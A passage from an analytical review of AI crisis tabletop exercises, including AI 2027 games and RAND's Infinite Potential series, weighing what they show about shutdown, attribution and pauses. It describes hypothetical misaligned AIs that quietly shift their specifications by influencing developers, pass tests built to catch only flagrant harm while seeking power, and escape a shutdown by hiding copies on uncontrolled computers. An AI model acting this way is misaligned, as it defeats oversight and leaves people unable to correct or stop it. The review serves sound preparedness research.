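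Developers write specifications that set out how their models should behave. A misaligned AI that obeys its specification and accepts correction by its developers is fairly safe while the specification is good. But if the AI can influence the people who write the specification, they may gradually change it to suit the AI's values, without the AI ever disobeying anyone. The player suggested that developers should perhaps put more weight on keeping AI correctable and, above all, on stopping it from exerting undue influence over its users.

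The player was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games, and a game cannot measure this. Either the human playing the AI persuades the other players, which tests that person's own persuasiveness, or the facilitator rules that the AI has succeeded. The possibility of a captured specification deserves developers' attention, but how quickly it happened in the game is weak evidence of how quickly it would happen in a company.

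The laboratories' safety tests in the game also failed to detect the problem. They mostly checked for openly harmful acts, which this AI's ethical limits ruled out, so it passed while still trying to gain power. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion and attributed this to the difficulty of building realistic situations in which to observe them. This finding doesn't depend on the AI player's skill. A developer can check whether any of its own tests would catch an AI that breaks no rules but steadily gains influence.

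Another failure was over who was entitled to give the AI orders. The players used OpenAI's published specification as their reference. To the extent that the AIs wanted to follow it, they put principles such as human rights first, then obedience to the system prompt, which is the standing set of instructions a model's operator gives it before anyone else uses it. When a power struggle broke out inside an American laboratory, it suddenly mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write that prompt. AIs with different prompts also came into conflict, although several of them might be running on the same model.

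One reader of the player's account objected that the game had too few AIs. The reader expected thousands or millions of equally intelligent AIs with separate goals, because most of an AI's aims come from its instructions. A participant in the game replied that the players had allowed for a great many goals, but that compute was very unequally distributed. AIs in OpenAI's data centres, all with essentially the same instructions, made up 20% of the AI population at first and a little over 50% at one point. The five largest factions controlled about 90% of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. Those figures make it reasonable to treat the world as having a handful of AI factions, but they are assumptions of the game. Power might be less concentrated if developers released their best models widely. The public had access to frontier AI during one phase of the game, and this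 made little difference to the result, though the player thought it might have mattered if there had been a pause.

Non-nuclear missile strikes also destroyed much of the world's computing hardware. Unexpectedly, this made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. If the world's data centres hold as much compute as Taiwan's factories can supply in 50 months, one month's production adds 2% to the stock. If strikes then destroy four-fifths of the data centres, a month's production adds 10% to what remains. Anyone who plans to deter a rival by threatening its data centres therefore has to consider who will control the chip factories afterwards. The player pointed out that Taiwan's factories could also become more important without an attack, if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip and made existing stocks less useful.

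### The shutdown that came too late

In a game in Washington, also based on *AI 2027*, the players included well-known AI thinkers and former senior officials. The AI went rogue in a way nobody could miss. The players agreed on an international shutdown and disconnected the servers everywhere, but at the end they largely agreed that they had lost.

The shutdown had taken several months. By then a very capable AI had copied itself to a few computers outside anyone's control and was hiding there. The players thought it would eventually outmanoeuvre everybody else and expand its power by hacking, manipulating people, or using some method none of them could imagine.

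This challenges plans that rely on containment and shutdown, because the players did almost everything such plans require. They received a clear warning, believed it and acted together across borders, which officials in other exercises have often found difficult. They still failed because they switched off the known servers without finding every copy.

However, the players did not play out the defeat. The session ended with their assessment, which they based partly on the belief that a superintelligence can always find some way to win. The result also depends on how much compute the escaped AI needed. If it could run on ordinary hardware, the players were probably right to be pessimistic. But if it needed thousands of specialised chips to run well, a few hidden computers would have left it slow or unable to run, and a worldwide shutdown would have removed most of the places it could go next.

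The delay is a more reliable finding. A government can find out now how long it would take to locate the large data centres on its territory, contact their operators and cut the power. If it would take months, a shutdown plan has a weakness regardless of what the escaped AI can do.

The player who described the game also noticed that the shutdown had removed every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. A single escaped superintelligence that faces only humans can wait for an opportunity. It would have a harder time against other powerful AIs, but perhaps only if people gave those AIs enough freedom to act at superhuman speed. People would then depend on those AIs as well.

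The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has described a more hopeful possibility, the "strategy-stealing assumption". If aligned AIs can use any strategy that a misaligned AI can use, the outcome of a conflict should depend on which side has more resources, and a lone fugitive would have very few. The argument requires somebody to have solved alignment first. The Washington players hadn't, so they had shut everything down to gain time to build systems they could understand and control. The game left them no good option, since they could either keep powerful AIs they didn't trust or face the fugitive without them.

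### Whether a person can play a superintelligence

Adler admitted that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence would produce. He also had the same half-hour to think as everybody else, while a real system could run many copies of itself at once.

A victory for the AI is better evidence of a weakness in a plan than a victory for the humans is of its strength. If the person playing the AI wins with a strategy devised in half an hour, a more intelligent system in the same position should do at least as well. If the humans win, that person may have missed a winning move. This also weakens the evidence from the easy human win in the American-led pause game, though less than it might, because a pause that stops an AI from becoming superhuman reduces the need for a player to imitate a superhuman AI.

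Even a victory for the AI depends on the facilitator, who decides whether a human player's proposal that the AI hack a bank or invent a weapon works. A generous facilitator can make up for the player's lack of superhuman ability and so decide the game. The players in Washington made a similar allowance when they attributed their defeat partly to methods they couldn't imagine. They may have been right, but no plan can pass a test that lets the opponent win by unspecified means.

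The human players aren't typical either. Many have read *AI 2027* and know that the AI in the game may be planning against them. Real officials might trust a helpful system for much longer. On the other hand, a person told to play a dangerous AI may cause more trouble than a real system with the same goals, because an uneventful game would disappoint everyone.

Having a person play the AI is most useful for studying what people would give an AI without any superhuman effort from it. The player can ask a company for network access and see whether it agrees, or offer two rival governments the same advice and see whether either checks it. The player can also notice, without special intelligence, that the laboratories only test for flagrant misconduct. These failures come from human decisions, so they would still be failures if the AI were cleverer. A human player can't show how a superintelligence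 would use a new scientific discovery, or how long any defence would hold against it.

### Shorter and adapted versions

Other groups have changed the length, size and subject of the exercise. Meetup's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* was an open event at which players chose roles such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek and interacted in ten-minute rounds, each representing a month. Game time passes at roughly the same speed as in half-hour rounds of three months, but players get more chances to react to each other.

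*The Endgame*, by D. Scott Phoenix, is a larger game in which about 40 people play AI companies, venture capitalists, the Chinese government and others over three rounds. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, written after an early preview in Berkeley, describes the concept as extremely interesting but too lightweight and underdeveloped. A commenter on it had also played an AI Futures game and felt they had learned about as much from that game in an hour and a half as from the longer one, though their session of the latter had taken more than six hours. They complained that in both games the results of creative strategies depended on whatever the facilitator could decide quickly. A longer game doesn't solve that problem if players use the extra time to make more moves for the same person to judge.

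The most thoroughly adapted version took place in Warsaw in September 2025, when 19 leaders of the animal-welfare movement played four rounds in three hours. Its organisers had first run the original exercise unchanged, then an earlier version about animals. The Warsaw game was set in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-controlled system for farming caged chickens domestically and in parts of Africa. American laboratories developed AGI after the second round.

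The players wanted to know whether the animal welfare movement's usual strategies would still work, and many of those strategies failed in the game. The American team banned cultivated meat by executive order in the first round, which removed a promising alternative to animal farming in that country. Public campaigns had no time to build support, and animal welfare received less attention as fears of war and food shortages grew.

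In one game, vegan staff at a major AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked at first, but once the company had AGI, it no longer needed them, and the American government ordered their dismissal. Staff who could stop a company's research by walking out today would lose that power as AI took over the research. Any plan that relies on employees to restrain AI companies would therefore be risky if it had them wait until late in an intelligence explosion to act.

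A pause on AI also collapsed quickly in the Warsaw game, which ended with the United States and China close to a world war. The earlier animal version ended in similar escalation. But both versions were adapted from the same exercise, which features a race between two powers, and the organisers later wished they had made players use more of their moves on animals and fewer on the race. The similar endings may therefore reflect the inherited design as much as the players' judgement. The organisers treat the results as a starting point for discussing strategy, not as a forecast.

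### What players can report

More than 30 games have been run, but only a few detailed public accounts exist. People are more likely to write about a game that surprised them or supported a point they already wanted to make. The AI Futures Project reports that many participants found the exercise helpful for their own thinking, but its description gives no survey results. Readers can't tell how often a pause succeeded, how many players changed their minds, or whether those players changed them in the same direction.

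Confidentiality makes the accounts harder to check. The person who described "Optimal China" didn't disclose their own role and played under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who was there. A reader can't find out whether anyone on the Chinese team knew much about Chinese politics, or ask the person who played the AI why its advice was so effective. There are good reasons for the rule, since an official or company employee may only be willing to propose seizing a laboratory or striking a data centre if nobody outside the room will learn who proposed it.

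The organisers could publish more and still protect the players by releasing an anonymous record of each game, with the starting conditions, the goals the AI player drew, the facilitator's most important rulings and the result. Records of all 30 games would at least let readers see whether pauses failed more often when the AI was misaligned, or when the American team opposed them.

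## Crisis exercises with officials: AI systems out of human control

The Washington players agreed to switch off the world's servers but needed months to do it. RAND's crisis exercises put players in the first days of such an emergency, before anyone has established that AI systems are responsible. The exercises concern loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, limit or shut down an AI system. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) says the 2026 International AI Safety Report described this risk as unusually ambiguous. The safety report found early signs of the relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that could lead to a loss of control. That assessment came before Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

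### The "Day After" method

RAND researchers developed the "Day After" method, which a 2003 RAND book on defence decision-making discusses. Players face a plausible crisis and work out what it means and how to respond. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI adapted the method to crises involving advanced AI and runs the exercises through a platform called Infinite Potential. In October 2025, RAND's Rich Girven described the aim as preparedness rather than prediction, and counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours.

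Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, explain why the exercises begin with a crisis. They expect the effects of AGI to be so large, and so uncertain in their details, that the US government will probably make policy mainly in response to particular incidents rather than in advance. They therefore think officials should prepare for those incidents now. This is a good argument for emergencies that leave time to respond, but it is weaker for an intelligence explosion in which the first serious incident comes too late for a response. An exercise that starts with a crisis also can't directly test a pause or any other plan for preventing it.

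An exercise lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. Some groups draw on their own professional experience, while others play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US President on security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. Players represent the interests of their post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it.

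In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse or takes an unexpected direction, and the players repeat these steps. The facilitator then asks them to judge their first response given what they now know. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to find earlier actions that could have prevented it or limited the damage.

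The organisers set the events 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today. This makes the exercise easier for busy officials to join, but it leaves out the rapid change that defines an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, AI systems can spread between turns, but no laboratory is using AI to build a more capable successor every few weeks.

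The organisers also write both turns in advance. If the players order every suspect data centre offline in the first turn, the second turn still begins with the agents spreading. The exercise is not quite a wargame by Perla's definition, and it can't show whether a plan would have worked.

### From a question to a playbook

During the discussion, a notetaker notes the issues on which the players' decisions depended, the capabilities they wished they had, and the playbooks they needed. A playbook is a response plan, written before a crisis, that sets out who does what. RAND analysts who watched the exercises then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario and write an after-action report.

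In the Robot Insurgency scenario, for example, players in every run asked whether the government could switch off only the most dangerous machines instead of all of them, and the analysts recorded this as a key issue. To answer that question in a real crisis, officials would need to know which machines were in use and be able to reach the companies that made and ran them. The analysts therefore listed targeted shutdown, in co-operation with those companies, as a desired capability. They also listed a playbook for taking vulnerable infrastructure offline without catastrophic harm to residents.

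Notetakers record what a discussion implies as well as what players explicitly request. Smith and colleagues often mark the difference, as when they write that the players' questions "implied" a need to know which systems were deployed in the United States. That inference is sound, but an analyst made it, and a different analyst might have inferred that the government needed stronger legal powers or that companies should stop connecting so many machines to the internet.

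### The Robot Insurgency players

RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time.

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
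| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the fourth run. The third run had one current or former government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The series was therefore more an exercise with officials and analysts than a test of how the US government would behave.

The officials had relevant experience. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. The former officials included deputy secretaries and other senior political appointees from several administrations, and some principals played roles they knew first-hand.

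RAND first looked for people whose current or most recent office dealt substantially with AI policy. It then added people from agencies whose national security work AGI might affect, people recommended by other invitees or by its own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI. Smith and colleagues wanted a mix of technical and non-technical people, as there would be in a real crisis. But probably few of the people who accepted an invitation to an exercise about AGI thought the subject absurd, and a real committee might include several who did.

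### An attack without an author

In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers have targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computer systems that control water and power. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players must decide how to respond, including whether to threaten or use military force against states that may be involved and whether to shut down digital systems.

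The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to act on their own, for example by taking control of factories. They haven't communicated with anyone, and nobody knows what they want.

In all four runs, the players debated who was behind the attack, because almost every other decision depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war, and the United States would need to respond assertively and prevent China from moving elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, Washington might want a broad international coalition that included China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, the United States and China would have to co-operate quickly to lock down networks and stop it from spreading.

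The players thought the United States could not do all of this at once. It would be very difficult to mobilise rapidly against China around Taiwan while asking for China's close help against an AI. A Chinese leader who saw American forces moving towards the strait would have good reason to suspect that a request to inspect Chinese networks was part of the attack.

A government could wait for better evidence. In an invented example, analysts put the chance of a Chinese attack at 60% and the chance of a rogue AI at 40%. A President who acts immediately on the more likely explanation has a 40% chance of choosing the wrong response. Three more days of analysis might reduce that to 10%. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay does less than 30% of the harm the wrong response would do.

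The lack of information made it more dangerous to act, but it also made it harder to wait, because the players feared further attacks. They said that uncertainty about what might come next would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Their partial answer was to look for no-regret actions, which are worth taking whatever the cause of the crisis proves to be. They suggested:

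- strengthening cyber defences around critical infrastructure and around military assets such as command and communications systems;
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised;
- preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

These actions would reduce the harm from waiting, so a government that had prepared them could spend longer on attribution. But they also cause harm. Isolating a data centre, for example, hurts any hospital whose records are there, whether or not the decision was right. Officials also have to find out which data centres are suspect, which requires some of the same technical analysis as identifying the attacker.

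The emphasis on attribution comes partly from the scenario. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity and listed the uncertainty about it among the first turn's decisions, so any group would have discussed it. The more useful finding is that the players' preferred responses to the different possible attackers conflicted. That came from their own judgement of what each attacker would require, which anyone can examine without accepting the rest of the scenario. The judgement may be too pessimistic, because two governments could exchange technical data about malicious software while keeping their forces on alert. But it gives planners a reason to work out such an arrangement in advance.

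The second turn also gave the players unusual certainty, confirming within a week that the agents were acting autonomously. A real government might still have only estimates of how likely this was, and even proof of it would not reveal who built the agents. If they had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would be the most at fault, but its help would also matter most. The players recognized part of this problem and wanted ways to identify an AI agent's origin or owner and to distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack.

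They expected much of the necessary expertise to come from AI companies, which employ most of the people who have it. That could mean asking a company to help determine whether its own model had caused the deaths. Slow attribution was also a problem in the exercises described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, where players struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and physical attack in time to respond.

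### Switching off some machines, or all of them

Players in every run wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected and to cut critical infrastructure off from the attack. They also doubted that the government could do either well.

A general shutdown seemed too crude and perhaps impossible to the players, who questioned whether the United States could carry one out. They also didn't know how much their emergency measures would harm the economy and people's lives, so they asked for estimates before deciding. In a real crisis, nobody could produce good estimates in an afternoon, so a government would have to prepare them beforehand.

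A selective shutdown would do less harm, but the players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first. With nothing better to use, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. A list like that can show that water supply matters, but not which pumping stations the agents could reach.

Officials would also need the co-operation of the companies, some of them abroad, that built, sold and operated the machines. Players considered shutdown switches, but an AI that had taken over a robot's software might be able to disable a switch that depended on it. Some therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines. In two runs, groups that worked backwards from the crisis raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the authorities stop every delivery robot in a city would also be useful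 to a hacker or to a government that wanted to stop a demonstration.

These doubts are among the strongest results of the exercise, because the government would face the same gaps after a large cyberattack by people. Officials can already check whether they have an inventory of the relevant machines, the legal power to order a shutdown and a telephone number for each operator. The exercise provides no evidence about whether a shutdown would stop the agents, because the players' orders could not affect the second turn.

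### Facing the agents

By the second turn, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the scenario described. All four groups still wanted to counterattack, but they didn't know which methods would work. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment over an area. They also wanted rules of engagement for this kind of opponent, and to better understand a rogue AI's possible motives so they could try to communicate with it.

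The groups agreed that they would need China's help and that a private channel to Beijing, set up before the crisis, would be useful. They also worried that China or another state would exploit the emergency to commit aggression, and asked for ways to deter it. Both requests make sense, but they bring back the conflict from the first turn. Even after the government knows that AI agents are responsible, it has to reassure China enough to gain its co-operation while warning it not to take advantage.

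In every run, some players also argued that only AI-based defences could cope with attacks of this kind, and wanted a plan to keep developing them during a crisis. But that work would need data centres, which the government might be trying to isolate or shut down. A plan would have to specify which computers could stay on, who would certify them as clean, and what would happen if that judgement were wrong. The Washington players had faced a related problem when their shutdown removed every AI that might have competed with the escaped one.

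Two of the groups discussed the public's role. Some players thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could make the damage worse and destroy systems needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus on what to tell people to do, though both wanted a communications plan.

All four groups recommended co-ordinating on a large scale with companies, allies and civil society. Only one pointed out what may be the most serious practical problem, that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications by then. A plan that relied on ordinary telephones and email could fail at the first step or be discovered by the agents. That group asked for secure communications that the government had set up beforehand.

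### Twenty-six more games

A later RAND synthesis on loss of control covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. The organisers used five scenarios: Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one for Europe and one for the Korean Peninsula. Robot Insurgency was not among them. The synthesis compiles what players thought they would need in a period when political legitimacy, the economy and technical control might all break down.

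Comparing results from different scenarios can help show whether players ask for a capability only because one scenario prompted them, which four runs of Robot Insurgency can't do. For example, players may ask for fast attribution after a cyberattack because the organisers have hidden the perpetrator. That explanation becomes less convincing if players also ask for it during an energy crisis in Europe and another in Korea. Smith and colleagues had planned such comparisons, hoping to find capabilities and playbooks that would be useful in several kinds of emergency.

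The comparison is limited because the five scenarios share organisers and a format built around issues, capabilities and playbooks. Players spend two hours discussing what they lack, so they have less reason to conclude that an existing institution would cope or that an expensive new capability would make no difference. There were also only 26 games, an average of about five per scenario.

RAND's series of games also overlap. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* also covers 26 games, from April 2025 to May 2026, and shares the Business and Civil Society scenario with the synthesis on loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from October 2025 to February 2026, which may include some of the same sessions. Adding the totals would therefore exaggerate the evidence, and a finding that appears in two reports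 may come partly from the same players.

In the economic series, players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling powerful AI could resist government oversight. The recommendations include giving government the ability to evaluate advanced AI without relying on developers' reports, and a playbook for dealing with dominant companies, with measures ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. Both would help with the attribution problem in Robot Insurgency, where officials might have to question the company whose experts were advising them.

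The analysts on that series used an internal AI tool to synthesise the notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. This makes it practical to compare dozens of sessions. A reviewer can fairly easily check a statement in the summary against the notes, but it is harder to notice that the summary has left out something that one group said once, as happened with the compromised telephones.

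### What emergency planners would add

Researchers have also written emergency plans for loss of control without running a game. The plans divide an incident into stages, from detection to recovery, and the exercises cover some stages much better than others.

Robot Insurgency starts after people have died and barely covers detection. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that early warning currently depends on tests before release and monitoring by developers, with little independent checking, and that a model may behave differently in tests than in use. It recommends a shared definition of loss of control, mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better tracking of compute. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank,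 applies the intelligence services' methods for spotting warning signs to the same problem. An exercise described in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* began at the detection stage, with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control inside an AI laboratory.

Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks for deciding when an incident has become an emergency. A year later, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France encountered a similar gap in three Day After exercises, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In each exercise, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' government had funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. Then a rival developer released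 an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone could download.

That scenario was about people misusing AI, not losing control of it in the sense of Robot Insurgency. But it is better evidence about governments than the Robot Insurgency runs, because more than 45 senior officials in three countries took part. The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because no one had agreed in advance what would count as one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

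Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers of *Intelligence Rising*, gives the most detailed comparison of responses in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). It divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization". Containment stops an AI from operating freely by cutting off what it depends on, such as data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Neutralisation removes the threat before anyone lifts those restrictions. Without it, an AI with hidden copies on other devices could start again when the power comes back.

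The playbooks from Robot Insurgency cover shutdown, diplomacy, public messaging, AI research and rules of engagement, but not when it would be safe to switch systems back on. This is probably because the second turn takes place a week after the attack and the session ends soon afterwards, so players never have to decide whether to restore power to a city while a copy of the AI might still be running there. They would face that question in a third turn set a month later.

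Gruetzemacher also distinguishes deliberate resistance by an AI from accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too quickly for people to supervise. He recommends responding to resistance with a planned series of increasingly severe measures, which people authorise and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that intervene automatically and that officials can reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast.

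The Robot Insurgency players would have struggled to use this distinction in the first turn, because they couldn't tell an accident from an attack. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, though he argues that a response should still work if both go badly. A government might achieve this by preparing the measures he lists for both kinds of incident, which at the middle level of severity include dividing up networks and restricting compute. It could do so before knowing which kind it faced, much as the players hoped to do with their no-regret actions.

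Gruetzemacher and the players agree most closely on resilience. Players in every run wanted backups for critical systems such as finance, food and health care. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to authorise a shutdown if they know the country can survive it. Without backups, they may all be unwilling to give the order, because losing electricity could kill people who depend on medical equipment and losing digital systems could interrupt supplies of food and medicine.

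Whether those preparations would be enough depends on how much control people have lost. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes minor "deviations", "bounded" loss of control, which people can contain with great difficulty, and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent. The players who thought a response nearly impossible were unsure whether they faced bounded or strict loss of control, and they had no way to find out within the scenario. It makes sense to accept enormous damage from a shutdown if people can still regain control, but not if the shutdown would achieve nothing.

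This agreement between exercises and plans is weaker confirmation than it appears, because many of the same people worked on both. Benjamin Boudreaux and Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, also published work in 2025 on responding to loss of control. Henri van Soest and Sana Zakaria co-wrote both the Somani report on emergency preparedness and the report on the European exercises. Researchers who already believe that governments lack thresholds may write scenarios in which that lack causes trouble, and may more readily notice such trouble in the exercise notes.

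### The case for short games, repeated

RAND keeps the exercises short mainly so that it can run them many times with different people. A senior official may give up two hours but not two days, and participants don't have to read anything beforehand. Since nobody knows what an AGI crisis would involve, Smith and colleagues value a wide range of experience more than a single elaborate simulation.

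The compromised telephones support their case. A problem that one group in four would notice has a 75% chance of going unnoticed in a single run, about a 32% chance in four runs, and about a 6% chance in ten. A longer game with the same people might not help as much, because they could spend the extra hours developing a plan that still relied on the telephone network. Repeating the game helps less when every group has the same blind spot, which is likely if RAND keeps inviting people who already work on AI policy.

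It also means a request shouldn't count for more just because more groups made it. All four groups wanted to counterattack the AI without knowing how, while only one group saw that it might not be able to communicate. Counting mentions would put the counterattack first. The exercises are better suited to listing possible failures than to ranking them.

The four runs also can't show that officials respond differently from analysts. As the organisers gained experience, they made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action to sharpen the discussion, which is sensible while an exercise is still being developed. But any difference in behaviour between the 11 officials in the last run and the mainly junior analysts in the one before could have been due to the officials' experience, the altered scenario or chance. The after-action report combines the findings from all the runs and sometimes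 notes how many runs a point came up in, but it doesn't compare the groups.

Smith and colleagues have proposed more informative future runs, in which players might already have a way to analyse and attribute the attack quickly, better protection for critical infrastructure, or a written playbook to criticise. If RAND gave these advantages to some groups but not others, and otherwise kept the scenario the same, it could see which ones changed the players' decisions. If groups that learned the attacker's identity on the first day still failed to agree on a response, faster attribution would be less useful than the first 50 players believed.

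## Crisis exercises with officials: rivalry with China, engineered viruses and unrest

RAND runs Two Moonshots in the same two-hour "Day After" format as Robot Insurgency. Players know from the start that their rival is China, whereas the Robot Insurgency players could not tell who had attacked them. The Two Moonshots players disagreed about how much AI would change the balance of power, and how soon.

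### Two Moonshots

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI. The players have to advise the President on how to respond to China and what to do for the company.

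Their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Suppose one player means a system that does most office work as well as a person, and another means a system that can take over AI research. The company wants access to classified data, which takes six months by the normal route. The first player expects AGI to spread through the economy over years, so six months hardly matters. The second expects an intelligence explosion and thinks the leader may be impossible to catch in four months, so following the normal route would have the same effect as refusing access.

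Players who believed that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Those procedures exist partly to catch mistakes, and the players who most wanted to skip them also relied most on a claim that the company had made while asking for help and that nobody outside it had checked. Players in general saw that they had to judge two technical claims, the Chinese timetable and the American threshold, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI brings a lasting advantage.

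Players also differed over which risks worried them most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding American companies up. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. These positions correspond to two of the main strategies for an intelligence explosion, keeping a national lead and agreeing on a pause. The exercise did little to show which is better, because players relied on beliefs about AI that they already held, and neither turn gave them evidence that could have changed those beliefs. Further runs would show how common each belief is among the people RAND invites, without showing which is right.

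To remove the obstacles to American progress, players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Power stations and data centres would probably take too long to build to help in a race that ends in 12 months. Laboratories could receive data in time, but a laboratory that holds classified records as well as the most advanced AI model is a much better target for spies.

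### Cyber Surprise

In Cyber Surprise, another scenario in RAND's series, players consider whether to copy, steal or disrupt a rival's AI model, and whether to disclose what they know about it.

These options interfere with one another. To steal a model, intelligence officers need continued access to the rival's network, and an attempt to disrupt the model would probably reveal that access. Disclosure would let companies and allies prepare their defences, but it would also reveal to the rival how much the United States had learned, and perhaps how. Building an equivalent model would reveal less, but it would take longer than stealing one. A stolen model would come with any hidden faults its developers had missed, and the United States would know less about how they had trained it.

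The order of decisions therefore matters as much as the choice. A government that discloses a vulnerability may lose the chance to steal through it, whereas one that steals first can still disclose later, though its own companies remain exposed in the meantime. Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage raises the same difficulty. The threat is credible only if the rival believes its systems are vulnerable, and a rival that believes this will look for the vulnerability and repair it.

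### Viral Uplift

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus has caused a global pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

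Players' recommendations depended largely on whether they saw AI as a force multiplier for biological weapons or as a game changer. If AI mainly helps people who already have laboratories and training, intelligence services can concentrate on a limited number of suspects. If it lets people without that background produce a dangerous virus, there are too many potential suspects to watch, and restricting AI models looks more attractive. The players debated whether to restrict models or focus on particular threat actors, what should trigger retaliation, and how much security measures should hold back science and commerce.

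The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. If a virus's cases double every four days, a system that detects it 12 days sooner finds it three doublings earlier, when there are an eighth as many cases. Deterrence does little against an accidental release, but early detection helps just as much whether the virus came from a state, a terrorist or an accident. That may be why players with different views of AI could agree on surveillance.

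Early warning is part of the strategy of resilience. In this scenario, prevention has failed by the time play begins, which makes surveillance look more urgent than it might have if the players had met a month before the release. Early detection also helps little without vaccines, treatments or protective equipment to follow it. Ten groups put surveillance first, which is good evidence that officials and experts would value it during a pandemic, but weaker evidence that a government with a fixed budget should prioritize it over keeping dangerous capabilities out of public models.

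### Societal Warfare

Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven games about unrest inside the United States. In the scenario, China uses an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and their worries about its safety, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the President's senior security advisers.

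The players had to choose a response before they knew for certain who was behind the attacks, and they concluded that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might not be enough against such a fast campaign. They also noticed that state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems under attack. All the players had federal roles, so nobody could say what a governor would have done. The communication gap is still easy to check by asking staff at state emergency offices whether they know whom to call about an attack on a data centre.

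RAND also reports that players thought hostile messages succeeded because people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. This is not a finding about the public, who were not in the game. The organisers wrote a scenario in which the campaign worked, and the players explained why. Their explanation supports some sensible advice, including help for displaced workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies, which would be worth having even without a Chinese campaign.

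During an intelligence explosion, citizens might protest against real risks and call for AI development to slow, while a foreign government amplified their message. Officials who had used this scenario to practise treating such protests as a possible foreign operation might discount an accurate warning. A game in which some protesters were right about the danger would test whether officials could respond to the danger and the foreign interference at once.

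### Companies and civil society

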